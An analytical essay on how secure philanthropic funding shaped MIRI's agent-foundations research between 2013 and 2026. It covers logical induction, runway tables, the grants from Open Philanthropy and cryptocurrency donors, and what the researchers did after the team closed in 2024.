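# Secure funding and unusual alignment research: did it keep agendas alive, and did it cut them off from feedback?

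## Unusual alignment research and who pays for it

Alignment research is technical work on getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than their overseers. Most of it consists of experiments on trained models. Company engineers adjust a model after its initial training so that it follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Other researchers trace how a model computes its answers, attack it to see how it fails, or build monitors that flag misbehaviour.

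AI companies do much of this research themselves. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research loosely estimated that their post-training teams had more than 500 full-time posts. Academic machine-learning groups also take part, some with public money. Two US government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offer university-led teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on making AI systems interpretable, controllable and robust, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The AI Security Institute, a British government body, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Nonprofits funded by philanthropic grants also do this research.

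One of those nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has taken quite a different approach. Founded in 2000, it turned in 2013 to mathematical and philosophical questions about what reasoning and decision-making are. Its researchers ran few experiments on trained models. Private donors paid for them to work for years on problems that most of their colleagues elsewhere thought unpromising.

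### What makes an agenda heterodox

A research agenda is heterodox if most experts and funders in the field at the time do not favour its problems or methods. Such an agenda may still be right, and it may have enough money, since one willing funder can sustain a programme that nearly everyone else passes over.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that looked closely at MIRI in 2016, knew of detailed public writing by the institute on value alignment from as early as 2001, when, it believed, very few others paid the problem much attention. (MIRI was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it was not the first to warn of danger from advanced AI.) By 2016 the concern was no longer unusual, at least among people who worked on AI safety, and MIRI stood out for its method instead. Open Philanthropy called the institute's approach and reasoning "highly unusual" compared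 with other safety work, and noted that the research often fell within no academic subfield, so few people were clearly qualified to judge it. It also expected MIRI to draw less money from traditional sources than most other research Open Philanthropy might support.

Whether research counts as unusual also depends on who is judging. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) website lists "orthodox" problems, meaning the core assumptions of one view of the field. One entry holds that corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, does not come naturally to any system that pursues a goal. MIRI counts early statements of the corrigibility problem among its contributions. So a problem can be orthodox within one circle of researchers while the institute that helped to pose it remains an outlier in the wider field.

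Arb Research's survey of the field gives a rough idea of the relative size of different agendas. For 2025, it lists ten outputs under agent foundations, MIRI's kind of theory; 44 under sparse coding, a technique for splitting a network's internal activity into readable pieces; and 57 under one heading for attacks on current models. The surveyors spent only about two hours on each entry, so the counts include only what they noticed.

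### What agent foundations studies

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what it means for an agent to reason, decide and trust when it is part of the world it acts in. Being part of that world causes most of the difficulty. A program that plays Go has a complete description of the game, and no move on the board can alter the program. An AI system acting in the real world runs on hardware that is part of that world, so events there can alter it. It is also far too small to hold a full model of its surroundings, and some of the things it must reason about are its own computations. MIRI's researchers call this situation embedded agency.

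MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) divides the subject into four areas. Embedded world-models concerns how an agent can represent a physical environment from which it is not sharply separated. Decision theory concerns how an agent should work out the consequences of actions, including those it will not take. Robust delegation covers the problems of building a highly capable agent that people can trust with a task, including corrigibility. Subsystem alignment concerns keeping the parts of an AI system from working against each other, and especially avoiding internal processes that pursue unintended goals.

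All this is rather abstract, and a single result conveys the flavour better than the list does.

### Logical induction

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), so nobody may be surer of A than of B. If the digit is in fact a 7, the claim follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning forces the probability to zero. The theory can represent uncertainty that more observation would resolve, such as uncertainty about coins and weather, but not uncertainty that more thinking would resolve. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the theory assumes agents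 already know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

In *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), five MIRI researchers relaxed that assumption by imagining a stock market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Its price on day *n*, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ that day, so 50 cents means 50%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-proving process publishes one proof after another.

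The traders in this market are betting strategies that a computer can work out in polynomial time, which roughly means that the computing needed doesn't grow too fast as the days go by. A trader exploits the market if, judged by everything proved so far, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

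Much sensible behaviour follows from that one condition. Suppose the price of some statement swung forever between 40 and 60 cents. A trader who never held more than one share could buy at 40 and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents on each swing without limit and at limited risk. The condition rules out such a strategy, so every price must eventually settle. Or suppose the market priced "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit of π after another. A trader could sell a share each time, pay out on about one in ten, and make around 20 cents a share on average. Prices on such claims must therefore approach 10 cents, even though the digits of π are not random. Yuan (2016) explains the digit result in much this way in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on a mathematics blog.

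Garrabrant and colleagues proved that prices like these exist by giving an algorithm that computes them. The algorithm runs through all the possible traders, caps the losses of each, and merges them into one trading firm. Each day it searches for prices at which the firm can make almost no profit, because if the firm cannot beat the market, no trader in it can. It can always find such prices because each trader's strategy must vary smoothly with the price, so a trader may not flip from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents.

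This settled a question the researchers had been stuck on. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), they already had simple methods for picking up patterns in what is provable, and others for picking up statistical patterns like those in the digits of π, but the two kinds of method seemed incompatible. Logical induction does both. If a mathematician like Ramanujan produces a stream of conjectures that are hard to prove but always turn out to be true, their prices rise well before the proofs arrive. Statements about the prices themselves don't cause contradictions either. For example, the price of a statement that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents" hovers extremely close to 50 cents.

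This work offers no immediate help to a machine-learning engineer who wants, for example, to stop a chatbot from stating falsehoods. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". The guarantees hold only in the long run, and they proved that no computable function can give, for every provable statement, the number of days that must pass before its price stays above, say, 99 cents. Such a function would provide a general test for whether a statement is provable, which is impossible. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and its users cannot direct it at a question they care about.

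"Logical Induction" bases its case for the work on a precedent. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out. Its basic recipe of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising the complicated ones is now common in statistics and machine learning. The paper expresses the hope that logical induction will have a similar influence. That hope is reasonable, but a funder could not expect to see it confirmed or refuted within the term of a normal grant.

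### Deconfusion

MIRI (2018), a strategy update published under the name of its director, Nate Soares, called the aim of such results "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gave the example of infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. He wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as muddled. By twenty he could think clearly about the matter, which he attributed to better concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out and anyone could now learn, rather than to being cleverer than those mathematicians.

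Soares thought that concepts like "optimization", and the idea of aiming an AI system at a goal, were roughly as poorly understood as infinity was before Cantor. On this view, a theorem such as logical induction is valuable because it offers a clue to how a reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical claims, even if it doesn't improve any product. But outsiders have little evidence for judging such work. Soares conceded that the evidence of progress lay mostly in abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations, and he guessed that most people outside MIRI would see the work as having academic but not practical interest.

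### The funders

A programme with that reputation needs patrons who will pay for something they cannot easily check. Few have done so on any scale.

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune still supplies most of its money. It says it has supported AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Manifund counts about $409 million in AI safety grants for 2025 alone. In 2016, Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI and granted it $500,000, despite strong reservations about its research.

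The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Part-time recommenders evaluate applications and propose how much each applicant should get. In 2025 they recommended about $34 million, 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder in 2026 and supplied nearly half of that year's $63 million main round. A researcher who applies to both institutions may therefore be applying for Moskovitz's money twice, though different people read the applications.

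The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017, made smaller grants, typically $10,000 to $150,000, to individuals and new projects. It gave away $5–6 million a year until 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in August 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a successor that will favour early-stage projects and be "tolerant of failure".

Individual donors have also mattered, including some who made their money in cryptocurrency. They can make large gifts quickly, without a committee, but they can change their plans just as quickly. Manifund reports that the foundation of Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. The money seems never to have arrived, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website.

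More conventional groups can spread this risk across several funders. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of frontier models, obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters. A group with an unusual agenda has fewer potential funders, so it matters more whether its current ones stay.

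### Two questions about secure money

Secure funding is money promised for long enough, and on loose enough terms, that the work can continue regardless of near-term results. The first question is whether such funding kept agendas like MIRI's alive. An agenda survives if competent people still work on its problems and build on its results, whether or not the founding institution still pays them. The second question is whether the same funding cut researchers off from feedback, meaning information outside their own judgement that could show the work to be wrong, irrelevant or too slow.

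Whether secure funding kept an agenda alive and whether it shielded researchers from feedback are separate questions, although both effects seem to depend on researchers keeping their jobs after a disappointing year. An agenda can continue after its patron's funding ends because volunteers or university departments take it up, in which case the patron's money may have mattered less than it appears. Shielding needs its own evidence that feedback fails to reach researchers, or fails to change what they do, because their income does not depend on it. A researcher with a safe salary may still read a hostile review and change course, while one without a safe salary may change course only to please a funder, who may be mistaken.

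Logical induction shows that feedback can be available on one part of a piece of work and not on another. Any competent mathematician could have found an error in the proof, whoever funded the work, and MIRI published an address for error reports. But no referee in 2016 could have said whether the theorem would ever help anyone build a safer AI system, and losing a grant would not have answered that question either.

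## How secure MIRI's funding was, 2013 to 2026

MIRI's funding was secure in some years and rather shaky in others, so any claim about how security affected its research has to specify the years. In November 2016 the institute could not afford to try out all the researchers it had in mind. At the end of 2021 it had $29.6 million, and it held no fundraiser until December 2025.

### Five measures

Outsiders can rarely observe directly whether near-term results decide a programme's future, but they can look at five features of an organisation's finances.

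Runway is how long an organisation could keep going with no new income, calculated as its reserves divided by its yearly spending. An institute that has $3 million and spends $2 million a year has a runway of eighteen months. The length of a funder's commitment also matters, because a three-year grant lets a researcher start a three-year project without having to make her case again each year, as she would with three one-year grants worth the same total.

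General support, a grant that the organisation may spend as it sees fit, gives it the most freedom. A grant for a named project usually ends with the project, so staff who give up on a failing idea may lose their pay. The number of independent funders matters because donors leave for their own reasons. Two donors are not independent if both draw on the same fortune or give only when the same market is up. It also matters whether the power to end support lies with one official, a committee, several hundred individuals or, once the money is in the bank, only the institute's own leaders.

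Funding can be secure in one of these ways but not in another. Several hundred small donors may be independent, but none has promised anything for next year. A foundation may promise three years of funding and then end all its support at once. A rough test is whether reserves and promised money would together cover the next two years of spending without new gifts.

MIRI aims to hold two years of reserves (MIRI 2025), which isn't generous for theoretical work. For example, MIRI has studied Vingean reflection, the problem of how a reasoner can trust the reasoning of a more capable successor. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) dates the last big step on this problem to late 2012. The researchers had planned to give it less attention in 2016, but then logical induction unexpectedly solved several of the outstanding puzzles. A group that had two years of money in late 2012 and received no new gifts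 would have closed before that happened.

### The institution, the job and the agenda

People who call MIRI's funding secure may mean that the institute could pay its bills, that its researchers could count on keeping their jobs, or that researchers would keep working on agent foundations. One of these can be true when another is not.

In 2016 a research fellowship at MIRI was a full-time permanent position, while assistant fellows had fixed terms of one or two years. MIRI compared the two posts to university faculty and postdocs. But even the permanent jobs depended on MIRI's funding, and it ended that year with enough money for about eighteen months. Three years later, MIRI wanted enough reserves to last 1.25 to 1.5 years, partly so that it could honor its salary commitments (MIRI 2019).

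MIRI also cut back one agenda for reasons that had no obvious connection to money. In 2016 it started a second programme, on the alignment of advanced machine-learning systems, which it expected to take about half of its time (MIRI, 2016). The next year was its best yet for fundraising. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) says that the researchers on that programme moved to other projects that year, and that the institute cut the work back, having found it less tractable than its other agendas.

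Something similar happened in 2020 on a larger scale. MIRI's leaders lost confidence in research directions they had begun in 2017, and MIRI (2020) reported that some staff were leaving as it moved away from the work that suited them. In the same post, MIRI thanked donors for support so strong that it would skip its winter fundraiser.

MIRI's accounts for later years show that it stayed solvent while its research agenda shrank. Research spending fell from $5.1 million in 2023 to $3.2 million in 2024, the year MIRI closed its agent-foundations team, according to its *Financial Statements* (2025). It fell again to $1.8 million in 2025, according to the *Financial Statements* for that year. Total spending rose from $7.1 million in 2023 to $7.7 million in 2025. If MIRI classified its 2025 costs as it did in its 2026 budget, which counts most AI policy work as research, then less than $1.8 million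 went to theory.

### Thirteen years of accounts

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects the institute's tax filings, which give its yearly spending and net assets (what it owned minus what it owed). The table below combines these with the audited figures for 2025. Runway is net assets at the end of a year divided by the next year's spending, using MIRI's projected spending of $8 million for 2026. The last column gives the result of the two-year test, counting instalments that Open Philanthropy had already promised.

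| End of | Spent that year | Net assets | Runway in years | Next two years covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $0.70M | $1.78M | 1.9 | No |
| 2014 | $0.95M | $2.19M | 1.3 | No |
| 2015 | $1.65M | $2.26M | 1.3 | No |
| 2016 | $1.76M | $3.10M | 1.5 | No |
| 2017 | $2.12M | $7.65M | 2.1 | Just, with promised money |
| 2018 | $3.66M | $8.91M | 1.5 | No |
| 2019 | $6.05M | $8.62M | 1.1 | No |
| 2020 | $7.72M | $9.56M | 1.4 | Yes, with promised money |
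| 2021 | $6.81M | $29.61M | 5.6 | Yes |
| 2022 | $5.33M | $23.76M | 3.5 | Yes |
| 2023 | $6.88M | $19.66M | 3.0 | Yes |
| 2024 | $6.51M | $15.24M | 2.0 | Almost |
| 2025 | $7.66M | $12.37M | 1.5 | No |

Net assets include some things that MIRI could not spend on salaries, such as equipment. The calculation also uses hindsight. In November 2018, for example, MIRI (2018) expected to spend about $4.8 million the following year, but it spent $6 million.

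The other features apply only to particular gifts. In the table below, the grant terms come from Open Philanthropy's pages on its support in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020, and the terms of the other gifts come from MIRI's announcements.

| Year | Donor and amount | Period | Limits on use | Who could end the support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy, $500,000 | One year | General grant | Open Philanthropy, a year later |
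| 2017 | Open Philanthropy, $3.75M | Three years | General support | Open Philanthropy, at the end of the term |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy, $2.65M | Two years | General support | A committee at Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy, $7.7M | Two years | General support | The same committee |
| 2021 | Anonymous, $15.6M | Five years | $2.5M a year until 2024, the rest in 2025 | Nobody outside MIRI |
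| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, $4.4M | Single gift | None announced | Nobody outside MIRI |
| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz, $10M | Single gift | None announced | Nobody outside MIRI |
| 2026 | Anonymous, $2.9M | Single gift | None announced | Nobody outside MIRI |

### From one fundraiser to the next, 2013 to 2016

MIRI's relatively long runway at the end of 2013 owed a lot to Jed McCaleb, whose single gift of the cryptocurrency Ripple made up a third of that year's contributions. Spending was also low. By 2015 MIRI was spending about as much as it took in. When Open Philanthropy examined its finances in 2016, MIRI had $2.4–2.6 million in reserve and a budget of about $2 million, enough for roughly 1.25 years. That September MIRI estimated its runway at about 14 months, based on a slightly larger budget for 2017.

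Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, which would have closed much of the funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. Because it had doubts about the research, it gave $500,000 for one year instead. It saw a strong chance of renewing the grant once, but thought it unlikely that it would still be renewing it two or three years later without a stronger case for the work. Funding on those terms depends on results, but with a delay.

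The 2016 fundraiser then fell about $160,000 short of its $750,000 target. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) reported that the year's revenue so far, including the new grant, would not cover the year's expenses. MIRI lacked the money to give three-month trials to all the candidates it wanted to try. An extra $75,000 a year would probably have meant one more trial over the next eighteen months.

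Donors closed the gap in December, so even these years could arguably be called secure. MIRI wanted stable funding "at the level of the donor community at large", and did not need each donor to give steadily. It had 571 funders in 2016. People who had given in 2015 gave 89% as much in total in 2016, whereas MIRI put the average for American charities at 46%. This loyalty made collapse unlikely, but MIRI still based its hiring on the outcome of each campaign, and no donor had to return.

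In 2016 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, or $6–8 million in the bank. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and other staff. MIRI would put anything above it into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety.

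On paper, MIRI reached his figure within about a year. It ended 2017 with $7.65 million and spent $3.66 million in 2018. It still held fundraisers in 2018 and 2019, because by then it wanted to hire about ten more research staff in two years.

### A hard case: half the budget for three years

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy promised MIRI $1.25 million a year for three years and said it aimed to support about half of MIRI's annual budget.

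The grant does well on length and freedom of use, but less well on independence from other people's decisions. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase was conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of any organisation's costs, because depending on one source would make the organisation's funding "fragile". The rule is sensible, but it leaves the grantee to raise the other half every year. Salaries made up most of MIRI's costs, so if it had failed to raise that half, it would have had to lay people off, whatever Open Philanthropy had promised.

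The grant was therefore not enough by itself, so whether MIRI's funding was secure also depends on its reserves. MIRI ended 2017 with $7.65 million and two grant instalments still to come, for a total of $10.15 million. It spent $9.71 million over the next two years, so it could just have covered its spending even if every other donor had stopped giving at the start of 2018.

Much of that margin came from luck. Contributions in 2017 came to $5.85 million, more than two and a half times the 2016 total, and about 42% arrived in cryptocurrency during a boom in its price. In the December fundraiser alone, cryptocurrency made up 66% of contributions, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). The largest cryptocurrency gifts in 2017 were $1.01 million from an anonymous donor and about $765,000 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Without the roughly $2.5 million of cryptocurrency,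 MIRI would have failed the two-year test at the rate it went on to spend. But MIRI chose that rate, and if it had kept to its 2017 budget of $2.1 million, the reserves and the promised grant would have lasted nearly five years.

MIRI's funding was only just secure at the end of 2017, and the three-year grant would not have been enough without the reserves.

### Growth used up the margin

MIRI used its windfall from the 2017 donations to expand. It said the money had led to more expenses-paid workshops for computer scientists, competitive salaries for senior technical hires, raises for staff who had accepted low pay, and a bigger summer internship programme. Its spending almost tripled between 2017 and 2019. Net assets grew by about $1 million over those two years, but its runway shrank from 2.1 years to 1.1.

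As MIRI grew, the three-year commitment also covered a smaller share of its spending. Each $1.25 million instalment was meant to be about half of the budget, but it came to a third of spending in 2018 and a fifth in 2019. Open Philanthropy added grants of $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. The 2020 grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant provided $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) put at roughly 60% of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy had said it usually tried not to provide more than half.

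Smaller donors could not easily have taken its place. The December 2019 fundraiser brought in $601,000 against a goal of $1 million, with no gift above $100,000. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* noted that one to four large donors strongly affected the total each year, and that a fair number of them gave once or sporadically. Low cryptocurrency prices may have reduced donations. MIRI's policy of keeping most results internal by default may also have reduced them, since several donors said they disagreed with the policy or could not judge work they had not seen.

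Institutional money was not always predictable either. MIRI had counted on $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports such research, but received $300,000. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was going to provide $1.46 million of the 2020 grant, but Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with him. Other funders covered his share, so MIRI lost nothing, which shows one advantage of a grantmaker with several sources of money.

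MIRI did pass the two-year test at the end of 2020. It had $9.56 million, with another $4.38 million due from Open Philanthropy, and it spent $12.1 million over 2021 and 2022. However, the promised money ran only through 2021, and one committee would have decided on any further funding.

### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

Two gifts removed that dependence in the spring of 2021. An anonymous investor gave 3,001 MKR, the voting tokens of the cryptocurrency project MakerDAO, and MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. Buterin then made a surprise gift of 1,050 units of Ethereum's currency, worth $4,378,159, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The tax filings show $25.6 million of revenue for the year, so the two donors supplied nearly four fifths of it.

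The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million in 2025. MIRI said in its newsletter that this worked "like a multi-year grant". It was better than a grant in one respect, because MIRI already held the money, so it owed no report before the next instalment and a fall in the price of the tokens could no longer reduce the gift's value.

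MIRI held $29.6 million at the end of 2021, of which about $13.1 million was still under this schedule. The other $16.5 million would have covered three years of spending at the 2022 rate. The full $29.6 million exceeded MIRI's total spending from 2022 through 2025 by about $3 million, not counting any new income.

New gifts became almost irrelevant to MIRI's survival. In 2024 it received about $600,000 in contributions and grants, less than a tenth of its spending, and earned $1.4 million on its investments. A donor who thought the research was going badly could put almost no financial pressure on MIRI. Its funding was most secure in these years, which began after its leaders had lost confidence in much of the work they were paying for. MIRI (2024) dates the first cuts to its alignment research to late 2020 and 2021.

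MIRI's financial security had come from a small number of people, many of whom had made money in cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000 since 2000, including Buterin, McCaleb and three anonymous cryptocurrency investors. The list has separate entries for the anonymous donors of 2017 and 2021, but the 2021 announcement described them as the same person, so the count may be slightly too high. Cryptocurrency gifts accounted for much of the rise in MIRI's income in 2017 and made 2021 by far its best year for income.

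### Short of money again, then not

By its own estimate, MIRI still had just over two years of reserves at the end of 2024, with $16 million in hand and expected spending of $6.5–7 million a year. It spent more than that in 2025, so the reserves were actually enough for almost exactly two years. By then MIRI had turned to warning the public and advising governments. It did not know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research would also fund this work, so changing the agenda had made the institution less secure.

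Late in 2025, MIRI expected to end the year with $10 million if it raised nothing more. At a projected annual budget of $8 million, that would last 1.25 years, the same runway as in 2016, though the budget was now about four times as large. (The audited figure in the table is higher partly because it includes donations that arrived in December.) Two years of reserves would have required $16 million, so MIRI set out to raise the remaining $6 million in its first fundraiser since 2019.

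MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million, which it had offered only as a match for other people's gifts. MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports that the anonymous donor then offered $2.9 million in January, and that Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Together with the $10 million MIRI already had, these sums come to about $26 million, or a little over three years of spending at $8 million a year.

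Moskovitz had funded MIRI before, through his foundation. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the foundation paid $6.24 million of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant. But the purpose of the funding had changed. In 2025 MIRI asked for money to expand its communications and policy teams, and said that it still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". The 2026 gifts secured MIRI's funding for several years, but gave people who wanted to work on agent foundations very little assurance of support.

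## Whether agent foundations survived

MIRI parted with its agent-foundations team in the summer of 2024, although it still had plenty of money and most of the team's research questions were still open. Two years later, former members were publishing papers, teaching newcomers and raising money for their own salaries. The agenda's ideas had survived much better than the funding for its researchers' salaries.

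### Four signs of survival

An outsider can check for four signs that an agenda survives: people earn a living from the work, they study the same problems as before, their new results use the old ones, and some organisation hires them, teaches them and raises money for them.

These signs don't always occur together. Amateurs can keep a subject going for decades without salaries, and an institute can keep its name and donors while its staff move on to other problems. The use of old results is probably the most reliable sign. People can restate a problem indefinitely, but the earlier work has no effect if every newcomer starts from scratch.

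Agent foundations can also survive without succeeding. It would succeed if its theory helped somebody build a safe AI system, or recognise an unsafe one in time. Alchemy survived for centuries and attracted able people such as Isaac Newton without ever turning lead into gold.

A researcher with a permanent job and a sympathetic director will probably keep working on last year's problem, so her persistence is weak evidence that she or anyone else would choose that problem afresh. It is better evidence if she continues after her salary ends, or if newcomers with nothing invested in the subject take it up. The closure of the agent foundations team provided a test of this kind.

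### From MIRI's main agenda to one of several

Agent foundations was MIRI's main research focus from 2013, and in 2016 it showed all four signs. MIRI employed people to work on it, some in permanent posts. Logical induction, the year's main result, also solved puzzles left over from earlier work.

In 2017 MIRI began a separate, largely secret set of research directions and moved much of its effort there. Agent foundations continued, but as one line of work among several. Scott Garrabrant, whom MIRI describes as the primary author of "Logical Induction", and his colleague Abram Demski restated the field's problems in *Embedded Agency*, which became a standard introduction to the subject.

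When MIRI changed its strategy in 2020, its leaders scaled back the work begun in 2017, which had failed, but continued to fund agent foundations. The agent foundations programme ended about four years later.

After 2020 MIRI had no single plan for solving alignment. Its researchers pursued their own lines of research, which the leaders thought worth funding but not promising enough to concentrate the institute on. In these years it is hardest to tell whether the work survived because people still believed in it or continued out of inertia. The gifts of 2021 had made money plentiful, so nobody had to win a new grant to keep the work going, and the leaders had modest hopes for it. Some of the researchers may have been as convinced as ever, but their staying doesn't show it.

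### The closure in 2024

In spring 2024 there was little public sign that the agent foundations team would soon be gone. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* said that public communication and policy change were now the institute's top priority, and that it was still supporting various technical research programmes.

Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent-foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had set up and "sponsored" the team. AI capabilities had since advanced quickly, and both had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in time.

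That objection is about speed. Someone can accept every theorem the team proved and agree that its questions matter, but still expect the answers to arrive too late. A theory that needs another twenty years won't help if dangerous systems are five years away, however good the theory is. MIRI's praise for the team's "stellar work" in the same announcement is consistent with this objection.

The reasoning fits poorly with the rest of MIRI's strategy. The institute was campaigning for an international halt to frontier AI development, and one reason to want a halt is that it gives slow research time to finish. If the campaign worked, the objection about speed would be much weaker. Soares and Yudkowsky answered that people should use a long halt to enhance human intelligence first, and let the smarter humans solve alignment. Whether their decision was sensible therefore depends partly on whether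 today's researchers could make useful progress even with decades to spare. If they could, MIRI was giving up work that would be valuable during the halt it was campaigning for.

MIRI's senior leaders considered two alternatives. They could give the team different questions to work on, or make it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives and administers money for a group that has no charity of its own. The group would have relied on restricted funding, meaning money earmarked for it. AI Impacts, another research group, already had such an arrangement with MIRI.

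The sponsorship plan would probably have required little from MIRI beyond some administration, so its rejection suggests that saving money was not the main motive. MIRI said only that parting ways "made the most sense". A clean break was reasonable in that a separate group could set its own agenda and approach donors who liked the mathematics but disliked MIRI's politics. But the team had no separate organisation ready to move into.

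### A secure institution and an insecure team

At the end of 2024, MIRI put its reserves at about two years of spending (MIRI 2024). It could easily have kept paying the agent foundations team for a while, so its financial security did not protect the team's place there.

The explanation is that MIRI's leaders controlled how the money was spent. Open Philanthropy's large grants were for general support, and the anonymous donor of 2021 had limited only how much MIRI could spend each year. Such terms protect an institution's leaders from their donors, but they don't stop the leaders from moving money away from a research team if they change their minds. The agent-foundations researchers in effect had a single funder, MIRI, and their position depended heavily on the opinion of two people there.

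A large grant restricted to agent foundations would have protected the team better but left MIRI less freedom. MIRI might have had to continue research it no longer believed in or return the money.

The closure also took research time before anyone lost a salary. In August 2024, Demski recalled in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that discussions of the decision had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year. Applying for grants and jobs then took more.

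### What the researchers did next

By then Demski had been out of work for a little over a month and had found no new funding. Several people, some of them at MIRI, had told him he would do better to continue roughly the same research than to switch to something else, and he decided to continue.

He also opened an account on Patreon, a website where people can support someone's work with monthly payments. He did not expect it to become his main income, but he liked the idea of being funded by many people who thought the work was good, rather than regularly having to justify it in grant applications. The highest tier was at first $50 a month, so a $100,000 salary would have required about 170 people at that level. Readers urged him to add more expensive tiers, and somebody soon signed up for one at $500.

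*Understanding Trust Project Update* (Demski, 2026) reports that Demski eventually obtained grants and donations during 2025 to cover that year and the next. In January 2026 he began raising money for 2027. He has personal runway beyond the years donors have funded, but he still has to ask them for money every year or two, which he never had to do as a MIRI employee.

Garrabrant's position is less clear. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists *Factored space models*, a paper he wrote with several colleagues on how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another, so he was still producing theory after he left. But MIRI's *Team* page no longer listed him among the staff in May 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published recommendations for 2025 include none in his name, though other donors may well be paying him.

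MIRI closed its agent foundations team but kept some ties to this kind of research. In May 2026 its staff page still listed a third researcher, Sam Eisenstat, under research, along with Benya Fallenstein, another of its long-standing theorists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a recommended $593,000 for the "Eisenstat Research Program". Half was to go to MIRI and half to Ashgro, a charity that receives grants for many small projects. MIRI was thus to receive earmarked money for one theorist's programme a year after it had declined to host a whole team on similar terms.

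The same round included a $202,000 recommendation for research led by James Payor, who published a result in 2025 on one of the problems Demski studies. No funder had committed to supporting any of these researchers for as long as the agenda's problems are likely to last.

### AFFINE

Several people set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), partly to give the former team its own institutional home. AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers.

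The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research and $79,000 for a project on algorithm design. Together these made up about 0.7% of the $34.33 million recommended in the round, and less than half of what Eisenstat's programme received. The two grants could support a few people for a year, but they could not replace MIRI as an employer.

The twelve recommenders behind AFFINE's $244,000 worked in three groups and included two of MIRI's leaders, Soares and chief executive Malo Bourgon. Both belonged to the main group of six, which accounted for $43,000. A group of three assigned to projects on freedom accounted for $161,000, and the remaining $40,000 came from an average of everyone's judgements. The published figures don't include individual votes, so we can't tell whether Soares or Bourgon favoured the grants. But the agenda could now get money from people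 other than the leaders who had given up on it. The fund also says its process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that all of them are excited to fund, which suits an agenda with few but keen supporters.

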